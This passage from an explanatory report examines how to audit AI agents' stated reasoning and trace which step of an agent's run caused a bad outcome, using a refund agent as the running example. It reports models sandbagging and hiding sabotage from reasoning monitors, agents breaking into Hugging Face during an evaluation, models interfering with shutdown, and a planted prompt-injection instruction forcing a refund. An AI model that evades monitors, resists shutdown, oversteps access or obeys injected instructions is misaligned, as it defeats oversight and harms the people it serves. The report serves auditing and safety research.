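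The improvement in the simulator's accuracy was much smaller, only about 2 points, on pairs where Hase and Potts changed what the question asked, for instance by naming a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". The training also did not carry over to cues that argue against an option. A model that had learned to report that a professor's view persuaded it to choose C did not become better at reporting that a remark had steered it away from B.

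Both limits matter for records. An order's age and the wording of a refund rule are part of the substance of a case, so changing them is more like the second kind of pair than like adding a professor's opinion. Business decisions also commonly involve evidence against an action, such as a fraud warning that dissuades an agent from giving a refund.

Another approach changes the input instead of the model. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a second model to check whether the explanation credits the hint. If it doesn't, software removes the hint and the first model answers again. Any answer that still follows the hint therefore comes with an explanation that credits it, so the system gets a perfect score of 1 on the hint test. The proof assumes that the second model never makes a mistake and that the first always gives the same answer to the same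 prompt. Under those conditions, the record is accurate about the hint because an uncredited hint could not have affected the final answer.

### Stored reasoning as testimony

The stated reasoning in a record comes from the AI whose decision is in question, so it is weaker evidence than an entry written by application code, such as the order's age, even though it appears to explain more.

How far the stated reasoning can be trusted depends on the two error rates in the table above. Suppose a shop believes that old notes in customers' files influence 20% of its refund decisions. Suppose that when a note has no influence, the agent's reasoning wrongly names it as a factor 5% of the time. Both numbers are invented, but the mention rates below are Chen and colleagues' figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Young's rounded average.

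| Mention rate when a note did sway the decision | Chance that it did if the reasoning is silent | Chance that it did if the reasoning credits it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 56% |
| 70% | 7% | 78% |

At the lower rate, if the reasoning doesn't mention a note, the shop should lower its estimate of the probability that the note had an effect only from 20% to 16%. Even at the higher rate, about one in five of the notes that the reasoning credits had no effect.

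Organisations routinely accept people's accounts of their own decisions, although these are also unreliable. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical fields others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas people often use a model's reasoning without such a check. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought. In its classification, 21.7% of the papers, including 14 of the 35 medical ones, relied on the chain of thought as a true account of a model's computation.

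Reading a model's stated reasoning can make a reviewer worse at finding violations. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports a simulation in which the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. The reviewing model missed 19% of the records with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of records or an explanation, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Exame also cites other tests in which the reasoning helped reviewers find problems that they missed when they saw only the actions.

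An auditor can still use the reasoning to decide what to test. The refund agent attributed its decision to the order's age, the gold membership and the small amount, and the shop can change each of these and rerun the request. The auditor has to search the stored prompt for possible factors that the reasoning left out, such as a threat in the customer's message or a line in the system instructions.

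## Whether stated reasoning drives the answer

Hint tests measure whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, but not whether the reasoning influenced the answer. Before approving the $80 refund, the agent wrote that the order was inside the 60-day window. A language model's reasoning is part of its input when it writes its answer, so that sentence may have led to the approval. But the agent might have approved the refund whatever it had written beforehand.

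The shop can find out by editing the text. For example, it could change "inside" to "outside", let the agent continue from there, and see whether it still approves.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

Many current tests build on four edits that Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tried in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

| Edit | What the tester does | What it checks |
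|---|---|---|
| Truncation | cuts the reasoning off partway and asks for the answer | whether the model needed the later steps |
| Inserted error | puts a mistake into one step and lets the model continue | whether the answer follows the text |
| Paraphrase | rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning | whether the exact wording matters |
| Filler | replaces the reasoning with meaningless text, such as a row of dots | whether extra length helps by itself |

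Lanham and colleagues found that how much models relied on their stated reasoning varied widely by task, and that larger models relied on it less on most tasks. Reworded reasoning still helped, but filler text in its place did not, so the benefit seems to come from the content of the steps.

Inserted errors are easiest to interpret when there is only one step to edit. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small networks on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97. Given 2 × 9 − 19, a network writes the step 18 − 19 and then the answer, 96 (−1 wrapped around). If a tester changes the 18 to 30, a network that works from the written step will answer 11, while one that works directly from the question will still answer 96. Without the edit, the two networks' outputs are identical, as are the logs of the age and tier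 systems.

Error-free training data fit both ways of working equally well, but the networks learned to follow the written step, even when a few of the steps in the training data were wrong. Once the errors passed a threshold, they switched to working from the question and mostly ignored the step. Wang and colleagues suggest that training favours the simpler rule, which takes one operation instead of two. These are toy networks, but they show that how much a model relies on its reasoning can depend on how accurate the reasoning in its training data was, and a log does not include that information.

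### Removing one sentence or keeping only one

For commercial models, whose weights are private, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a test that needs only ordinary access and costs about $1 to $2 per model and task. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time, then tried each sentence alone:

- Necessity = the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer
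- Sufficiency = the share of sentences that lead to the same answer when presented alone
- Score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including classifying film reviews as positive or negative and solving school maths problems. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
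|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

For most of the models, removing a single sentence rarely changed the answer. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative if it also fails to improve accuracy. But sentences can be redundant in the same way as retrieved documents. When GPT-5.4 read a review that called a film "very, very slow", it wrote five steps that all pointed towards "negative". Any four of them still point to that answer, so removing one doesn't show whether the model ignored its reasoning or had more of it than it needed.

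The researchers' follow-up suggests that redundancy matters. They wrote reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three models whose steps had seemed decorative, necessity was 28% to 35% on these reviews, compared with 3% to 18% on reviews with a single cue.

Kimi-K2.5 got 96% of the maths problems right with reasoning and 2% without, so it needed to write something. Yet removing a sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time, and a single sentence was enough 91% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the structure of the reasoning helps while the individual steps are interchangeable. But Kimi may have filled the gaps with new reasoning when it received an incomplete text. In that case, the test would measure how well the model recovers from a missing sentence, and would be weak evidence of whether the sentence mattered in the original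 run.

In the main result, sentences in the reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini were necessary 74% to 88% of the time on five of the six tasks, and 24% of the time on medical questions. The figures for the review task are hard to trust. That task has only two possible answers, so random guesses would match the original answer about half the time, but single sentences led to the same answer just 1.6% of the time. Either those sentences pushed o4-mini to the opposite answer almost every time, or the model often failed to give a usable answer and the scoring counted that as a change. The second explanation seems more likely, and such failures could also have inflated the necessity figure.

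Basu and Chakraborty credit the high scores to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. They contrast o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 with the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok-4, which scored poorly. But xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained that mode, and the researchers classed the mode as lacking such training because of how it behaved, so its low scores can't count as evidence for their explanation. Nemotron-Ultra, which they put in the same class, had a necessity of 89% on maths.

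In one smaller experiment, the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote more steps (17.6 on average instead of 12.3), but necessity rose only slightly, from 14.1% to 15.4%. A company that asks its agent to justify every step will probably get longer records without making the agent rely on the steps any more than before.

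### Blocking the path from prompt to answer

With access to a model's weights, a tester can leave the text alone and control what the model reads. When a model writes its answer, it can draw on the prompt, on its reasoning, or on both. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call reasoning faithful if the information that determines the answer passes through the reasoning instead of going straight from the prompt to the answer. With P for the prompt, C for the reasoning and A for the answer, they require three properties:

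- Sufficiency: the reasoning as a whole leaves little doubt about the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

They test for the last two by blocking the model's attention to either the prompt or the reasoning while it writes the answer. They then use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes, to measure how much this shifts the probabilities of the possible answers. The table shows this calculation for two refund agents, with invented probabilities.

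| | Agent that relies on its reasoning | Agent that relies on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of approval, nothing blocked | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability with the prompt blocked | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Probability with the reasoning blocked | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| KL divergence from blocking the prompt | 0.003 | 0.49 |
| KL divergence from blocking the reasoning | 0.70 | 0.001 |

Blocking the prompt at the last stage may not remove all of its direct influence. The model processed its reasoning while it had access to the prompt, so its internal states for the reasoning could hold information that the written words don't express.

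Jia and colleagues also used a second kind of measure, based on how much the answer would shift if each word's internal representation changed very slightly. They tested the measures on two models, using science questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Consistent with those rates, the entropy and sensitivity measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The divergence from blocking the reasoning incorrectly ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as more faithful.

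That result is a reason to be wary of the most intuitive of these measures, but it only weakly supports the others, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank two models correctly half the time. The check also uses mention of the hint as the standard of faithfulness, a standard that Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

A record can also have all three properties and still mislead. In the earlier case of the dented box, the agent's reasoning never mentions the customer's threat of a bad review, yet it is sufficient, complete and necessary. It is sufficient because the agent's sentences about the box point clearly to approval. It is complete because the threat affected the decision only through those sentences, so once they are known, knowing about the threat doesn't help predict the decision. It is necessary because changing the sentences would change the decision.

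### Correcting an error or ignoring it

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, also inserted errors into the reasoning of a system based on GPT-4o and described as an agent. After the system answered a question, Khanzadeh reversed the logic of its first reasoning step and had it continue from there. A second model judged how similar the new answer was to the original. Khanzadeh counted a violation of faithfulness if the two were nearly the same despite the contradiction. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for maths.

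In one case, the altered first step denied that humans cause global warming, but the agent's final answer barely changed. Khanzadeh takes such results as proof that the reasoning is "Reasoning Theater" and that the decision comes from what the model learned in training.

The answer may also stay the same because the agent corrects the altered reasoning. If the shop changes the refund agent's first sentence to "The order is 400 days old," the agent might continue, "Wait, the order record shows 40 days, which is inside the window," and still approve the refund. In that case, the agent read its reasoning, compared it with the prompt and fixed the error, so the unchanged answer doesn't show that it ignored the reasoning.

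Khanzadeh reports that agents often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to their original view. He calls this good for accuracy but "catastrophic" for faithfulness. That conclusion doesn't follow, because his violation rate does not distinguish agents that corrected the error from agents that ignored it. The sample is also unclear. The paper describes 500 questions in one place and 30 audited reasoning texts in another, and its three percentages could not all have come from 30 texts.

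Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, separate the two explanations:

1. They take a question that the model answered correctly in at least three written steps.
2. They corrupt one step, for instance by changing a number or confidently asserting a wrong answer, and delete everything after it.
3. They make the model continue from the corrupted step, in the same response. Asking for the answer in a new turn would let the model start again from the question.
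4. Another language model sorts the results into three groups: the model followed the error to a wrong answer, corrected it openly, or carried on correctly without mentioning it.

The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, over 21,238 continuations.

| Questions | Accuracy before any edit | Carried on without comment | Corrected the error openly | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
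| School maths | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On the exam questions, nearly half of the cases in which the answer stayed correct involved an open correction. A test based only on the answer would have counted all of these corrections as ignored reasoning.

The split between the two middle columns is unreliable. When Jia and Mu reworded the judge's instructions, the share of correct continuations it labelled as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labelled a sample of 500 agreed 97.4% of the time, so the distinction seems clear. When they disagreed with the judge, it was mostly because they found no correction where it had labelled one, so open corrections were probably rarer than the table suggests. The share of continuations that followed the error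 didn't depend on how the judge's instructions were worded.

If a model ignores a corrupted step without comment, that doesn't show its written reasoning was useless. For example, if a tester changes "2 boxes" to "7 boxes", the model might still use 2 in its next step and do the rest of the calculation in writing. Its answer may depend on those later steps.

### Does the text matter more on harder tasks?

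The best argument for trusting written reasoning applies to hard tasks. A model does a limited amount of processing for each word it writes, which may be too little for a long calculation, but it can write down intermediate results and build on them. On such tasks, some of the computation has to happen in the text. Emmons and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind distinguish reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that only rationalises it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also argued in 2025 that reasoning can be highly informative about complex behaviour even when models fail to mention simple hints.

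Jia and Mu's results fit this argument. The model followed inserted errors about ten times as often on the hard puzzles as on school maths. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the errors in the maths problems were changed numbers or operations, while those in the puzzles were mostly false statements in words. Jia and Mu therefore also tested errors in words on school maths, which misled the model on only 6.5% of attempts, and changed numbers on a harder arithmetic task, which misled it on 64.5%.

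Their statistical analysis attributes 98.8% of the explained variation to the difficulty of the task and 0.8% to the type of error. The 0.8% looks too low for at least one task, the harder arithmetic, where errors in words misled the model roughly 20% of the time, about a third as often as changed numbers did. Still, difficulty seems to matter a good deal. Among exam questions with the same format and the same types of error, the rate was 7.5% for high-school psychology and 53.7% for a subject called global facts. A second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same general pattern.

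The third model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, followed fewer errors overall, which Jia and Mu attribute to its training to check its work. Basu and Chakraborty found that larger models from the same family needed more than 90% of their steps on school maths. Both results can hold, because a model can need its written steps and still not follow a wrong one. But two testers who each used a different one of these methods would reach opposite conclusions about whether the reasoning mattered.

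Jia and Mu warn that a model's written reasoning may reveal little to a monitor on easy tasks, and that on hard tasks the model may act on a mistake before the monitor can intervene. Only the first problem affects an auditor who reads the record later, since a mistake that led to a wrong answer is still in the record.

The shop's refund decision is easy. The agent has to compare 40 days with 60, which it can surely do without writing anything down. The difficulty argument therefore gives little reason to think that the sentence about the window caused the approval. Many decisions that organisations record are probably like this, with a simple rule, a few facts and a model far more capable than the task requires.

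### Reasoning in more capable models

Which tasks are hard also changes as models improve. As the previous section noted, GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage.

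Most of this evidence comes from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring, so it shows what the model can do more than what it normally does. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals one line of reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning, which would fit the difficulty argument. However, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as reporting lower monitorability at most output lengths, so the decline can't be due only to Astra writing less.

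The trend seems to have continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that the newer Astra is better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

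In AISI's simulation from the previous section, a reviewing model missed more violations when it could also read the full reasoning. The simulation measured how the reasoning affected the reviewer, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning drove the actions. A sincere but mistaken argument for breaking a rule could both cause the violation and persuade the reviewer that nothing was wrong. The reviewer and the reviewed model were both versions of Astra, and Exame reports AISI's concern that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, which limited its choice of reviewer. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. An organisation that has one model review another's records could partly avoid shared blind spots by using a reviewer from a different developer.

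### Finding out why a model did something

People often read a model's reasoning to learn its motive, especially after an incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR examined records of the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and concluded in August that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

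Records like these can establish what the agents did, in what order, and what reasons they wrote at the time. If many agents wrote about the scorer before they attacked, and their actions were aimed at finding out about it, the explanation is a good one. But the records alone can't establish that the agents would not have attacked Hugging Face if somebody had told them how the scorer worked. Establishing that would require comparing new runs where the scorer was explained with runs where it wasn't.

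Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, ran such a comparison on a simpler case. Earlier experiments had found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of tasks, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the reasoning of one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that it seemed to treat finishing the tasks as its most important instruction. When they edited the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over the tasks, the interference stopped.

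The edit shows that unclear priorities affected the model's behavior in that experiment. It is also evidence against the idea that the model would resist shutdown whatever its instructions. It doesn't entirely rule out a wish to avoid shutdown, because a model with such a wish might still obey a clear order. The conclusion about unclear priorities doesn't depend on the model's reasoning being accurate. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the reasoning only to choose which sentence of the prompt to change, and if it had led them to change the wrong one, the model would probably have gone on interfering.

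## Finding which step of an agent's run caused the outcome

The shutdown experiment tested a sentence that was in the prompt from the start of the run. But an agent may search, reason and call tools dozens of times before something goes wrong, and an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know at which step to intervene. The log lists the steps in order, and the step that did the damage is the obvious one to blame.

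### The step that acts and the step that decides

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives an example of why blaming the step where the harm occurs can be wrong. A customer's message to a support agent contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The money leaves at the tool call, but the call only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier. An agent rerun from the tool call would almost certainly issue the refund again, while one rerun from the decision might refuse.

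Extra checks on the refund tool could still stop the payment, but they wouldn't make the agent less likely to follow planted instructions, which might lead it to leak a customer's address next time.

### Finding the step by reading the log

An engineer could ask another model to read the log and name the faulty step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using Who&When, a dataset they built from 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking this error in the logs, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own first labels. They did not correct the steps and rerun the systems, so the labels are informed guesses about what a correction would have done.

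The best of three methods had GPT-4o read the log one step at a time and stop at the first mistake it saw. It found the marked step 14.2% of the time. This widely quoted figure is an average of four quite different results:

| Logs | Model knew the right answer to the task | Model didn't know it | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically built teams, up to 10 steps | 25.5% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
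| One hand-built team, up to 130 steps | 7.0% | 8.8% | 4.2% |

On the short logs, GPT-4o did about as well as guessing. On the longest ones, its accuracy was close to zero.

Newer scores on the same dataset are somewhat higher. *DeFA* (2026) reports 22.3% to 27.2% for the same step-by-step method with three different models, and about 60% if an answer within three steps of the marked one counts as correct. Liao, Zhai and colleagues first trace how an error spreads through the run, and report gains of 3 to 4 percentage points over the previous best method (*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). *VERSE* (2026) found that models reading a log identify the kind of failure far more reliably than the step that caused it.

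The scores are low partly because many failures have no single decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined 596 failed runs on airline and retail tasks. At each point in a run, it checked whether the remaining correct actions could still produce the right final result. Only 66 runs had a step where the answer changed from yes to no. In many of the other 530, the agent presumably never took an action it should have taken.

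In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical step in failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. This shows that the annotators read the logs in the same way, but they could all be wrong about what correcting that step would have done.

The benchmark Who&When Pro avoids this problem by planting the error. Its developers altered one step of a successful run and kept the cases that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause (*ReCast*, 2026). But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the planted errors carry cues that let a simple predictor locate them without checking whether the step was wrong. A high score on the benchmark may therefore not show that a method can find the mistakes agents make on their own.

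Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that even a skilled reader can't overcome the limits of a log without an experiment. They met those limits in their own study of a collection of attacks on AI agents. The harmful text arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the attacks that worked, but 84.6% of the test tasks they could classify delivered it that way, so the first figure doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they could not tell whether the route made any difference.

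### Rerunning from each step

Shah instead goes back to a step, changes something and lets the agent continue. He treats a run as a causal model. At each step, the agent has a state (its instructions, the tool descriptions and all messages so far). The agent's model chooses an action based on that state, with some randomness, and a tool returns a result, which becomes part of the next state. At the end, a rule the user supplies scores the outcome between 0 and 1.

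A tester can intervene on a step in five ways:

- Resample it, so that the same model chooses again from the same state.
- Force a particular action, such as asking a manager instead of calling the refund tool.
- Replace what a tool returned, for instance changing the order's age from 40 days to 70.
- Edit the earlier messages, for instance to remove the planted instruction.
- Use a different model from that step onwards.

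After any of these interventions, the agent makes all its later choices again. Shah's software repeats each intervention many times and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval.

He bases his search for the cause on resampling because it changes only the choice at one step. If the outcome is just as bad whenever the agent chooses again, that choice probably wasn't the cause. The table shows how this might look for the planted instruction, with invented numbers and 100 reruns from each step.

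| Step resampled | Reruns that end in a refund |
|---|---|
| Order lookup | 40 |
| Decision to refund | 40 |
| Refund tool call | 100 |
| Confirmation message | 100 |

The harmless lookup appears to matter as much as the decision. When the tester reruns the agent from the lookup, the agent also decides again about the refund, and 60 times out of 100 it decides differently. Every step before the real cause can show a large effect for the same reason, so the tester can't locate the cause from the size of the effect.

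Shah therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, which defines the cause as the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here, that step is the decision, because choosing again at a later step no longer rescues the run. Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step run in which he had made the middle step pivotal, and the rule correctly identified that step.

Which step the rule picks can depend on how many reruns the tester does. If resampling the tool call avoided the refund 3% of the time, 20 reruns would probably miss this effect, and the rule would pick the decision. With 2,000 reruns, the effect would be clearly above zero, and the rule would pick the tool call.

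### Failures that need two steps

Resampling single steps also goes wrong when two mistakes cause a failure only in combination. Shah tested this on an artificial run in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The total effect he gives, 1 − q² = 0.91, implies that each step goes wrong with probability q = 0.3 when the agent chooses again. The chance of a bad outcome then depends on how many of the two steps the tester holds at the mistake actually made:

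| Steps held at their actual mistake | Chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Either one | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Resampling from the earlier step also redraws the later one, so the chance of the outcome falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Resampling only the later step lowers the chance to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, more than the total drop of 0.91 to be explained.

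Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over every order in which the steps can be held, divide the total correctly. A step adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it is held first and 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 if it is held second. The average is 0.455 for each step, so the two values sum to 0.91. Shah's software estimates these values from randomly chosen orders. It returned 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about 0 for a third step that had no influence.

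### Replacing a step with a better one

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) substitutes a corrected step instead of letting the agent choose again. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections. The software inserts each one and works out how the rest of the run would go. The step gets a responsibility score of 1 if any of the three corrections turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

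CausalFlow can give a different answer from resampling. If an agent misreads the refund rule the same way every time, resampling that step changes nothing, so the step's measured effect is zero. Correcting the reading would fix the run, so CausalFlow would give the step a score of 1. But CausalFlow can also give a 1 to a step that introduced no error, because a correction late in the run may undo an earlier mistake.

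Bonagiri and colleagues repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) across four sets of tasks, but two features of their method weaken this evidence. For the two sets that required web searches, they had a language model predict whether the altered run would succeed instead of running it. Their prompts for corrections also included the right answer to the task, with an instruction not to use it directly. When they removed the answer, the repair rate on the harder set of web questions fell by 21 percentage points from 21.9%, so nearly all of those repairs seem to have depended on having the answer in the prompt.

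An altered run may also succeed by luck, since the agent gets another try at every later step. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) correct for this with a placebo. They restore a simulated shop to its state before a chosen step, insert the corrected action and let the original agent continue five times. For the placebo, they do the same with the agent's original action. The difference in success rates is the effect of the correction.

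As a placebo, Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and replayed the original action, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded without any correction. Counting every success as a repair would have wrongly credited the correction with all of these.

Each of 13 recent models received the logs of 62 failed runs, was told that the runs had failed, and had to propose one replacement action. Grok 4.7's proposals raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5's raised it the least, by 32.3. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Current models can therefore diagnose failures much better than the Who&When scores suggest, at least when they know that a run failed. The tasks differ, though, because a diagnosis here only has to lead to a repair, not match a person's label.

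In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, but its email was missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five tries, compared with one under the placebo. Two models instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes, versus none with the placebo. Another model changed a refund amount at step 42, which reduced successes from three under the placebo to none. No single step explains this failure, because interventions at steps 34 and 43 both helped.

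Agreement between models was also a poor guide to which repairs work. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, but its repairs ranked eighth. Across all 13 models, the correlation between choosing the most popular step and repairing the run was only 0.43. Canale and Soulis caution that an effective repair may not be at the step where the failure began.

### A four-step run with a known answer

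On a real run, nobody knows the true cause, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. Mahale therefore built an artificial chain of four steps, each with a value of 0 or 1:

- Step 0 is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 1, a retrieval, is a coin flip that affects both the tool call and the outcome.
- Step 2 is another coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 3, a tool call, copies the retrieval's value with probability q = 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise.

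The outcome is y = w × (retrieval) + (1 − w) × (tool call), with w = 0.5. In the run Mahale works through, the four steps have the values 0, 1, 1 and 1, so y = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The tool call copies the retrieval if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.9, and in this run the number was 0.770.

Mahale resamples one step at a time and compares the average outcome with the actual one. He does this in three ways, which differ only in how they treat the later steps:

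- **Effect under fresh randomness:** the later steps choose again with new random numbers. This is what Shah's method measures.
- **Effect under the original randomness:** the later steps choose again, but with the random numbers they had in the actual run.
- **Direct effect:** the later steps keep the values they actually had.

Subtracting the direct effect from the effect under the original randomness gives the part that passes through later steps.

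| Step | Fresh randomness | Original randomness | Direct effect | Through later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 (no influence) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (tool call) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Under fresh randomness, step 0 gets the same score as the decisive retrieval. When the tester resamples the retrieval, it comes out as 1 in half of the cases. The tool call and the outcome then also average 0.5, which is 0.50 below the actual outcome of 1. Resampling step 0 also resamples the retrieval, which comes later in the run, so the average outcome is again 0.5.

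Steps 2 and 3 have the same score for a similar reason. In both cases the retrieval stays at 1, and the tool call is sampled again and copies it 90% of the time. The average outcome is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, an effect of −0.05. Mahale proves that both pairs of scores match on every possible run of the chain, so more reruns would only give more precise estimates of the same two numbers.

Reusing the original random numbers removes the false effects. If step 0 changes while the retrieval and the tool call keep their random numbers, they make the same choices and the outcome stays at 1. If the retrieval changes to 0, the tool call keeps its random number, 0.770, so it copies the 0 and the outcome is 0. The resampled retrieval is 0 half the time, so the average outcome is 0.5 and the effect is −0.50.

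For the direct effect, the tool call stays at 1 whatever the retrieval value is. The outcome is 1 if the retrieval is 1 and 0.5 if it is 0, which averages 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. However, when the retrieval is 0, the tool call would normally be 1 only 10% of the time. Mahale recommends reporting that percentage next to any direct effect, because a low percentage means the estimate relies on runs the system would rarely produce.

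### When a decisive step scores zero

Reusing the original randomness can also hide a real cause. Suppose the tool call's random number had been 0.95, so that the tool call did the opposite of the retrieval. The retrieval was 1, the tool call was 0, and the outcome was 0.5. If the tester now changes the retrieval to 0 and keeps the 0.95, the tool call becomes 1 and the outcome is again 0.5. The two changes cancel, so the retrieval's measured effect is exactly zero.

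Holding the tool call at 0 shows that the retrieval affected the outcome. The outcome is then 0.5 when the retrieval is 1 and 0 when the retrieval is 0, which gives a direct effect of −0.25. Using fresh randomness doesn't show this, because the average outcome is then 0.5, the same as the actual outcome.

The number is 0.9 or above on about one run in ten (9.7% of Mahale's 20,000 simulated runs). The effect is exactly zero only when the two routes have equal weight, and Mahale found no exact zeros at the five other values of w he tried. He kept w at 0.5 because it is the worst case for his own method. Real systems will rarely have exactly equal weights, but they could come close. With w = 0.45, the effect on those runs would be only 0.05, which is small enough for a tester to dismiss.

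A step can also score zero because resampling never changes it. If q is 1, the tool call always copies the retrieval, so resampling gives the same value every time and all three effects are zero. Such a zero doesn't show what a different action would have done, so Mahale wants testers to report how often resampling changed the step. This problem is likely to be common with real agents. For example, a capable model that reads "refund orders up to 60 days after purchase" and an order age of 40 days will probably make the same choice on nearly every try.

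### Why two sound rules pick different steps

Mahale ran Shah's point-of-commitment rule on 60 runs of the chain and compared it with a rule that picks the step with the largest effect under the original randomness. Shah's rule picked the tool call in all 60 runs, while the largest-effect rule picked the retrieval in 52. In the other eight, the retrieval's effect probably cancelled out, since a separate check of 60 runs found effects of exactly zero at the same rate.

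Shah's rule looks for the last step where choosing again can still change the outcome. In Mahale's chain, that step is the tool call, because it departs from the retrieval 10% of the time. Blaming the tool call is a mistake in the example Shah used to introduce the rule, because the refund call there follows automatically from the decision.

Mahale doesn't treat the disagreement as an error by either rule, because the two rules answer different questions. Shah's rule finds the last point at which the run could still have gone differently, while the other finds the step whose own choice made the most difference. A shop that wants to stop bad refunds before they go out might put a check at the tool call, while one that wants fewer of them to arise should improve the retrieval. An investigator who reports only that "step 3 caused the refund" leaves out which question they asked, and on this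 chain the answer depends on the question in 52 of 60 cases.

### When a step pushes in both directions

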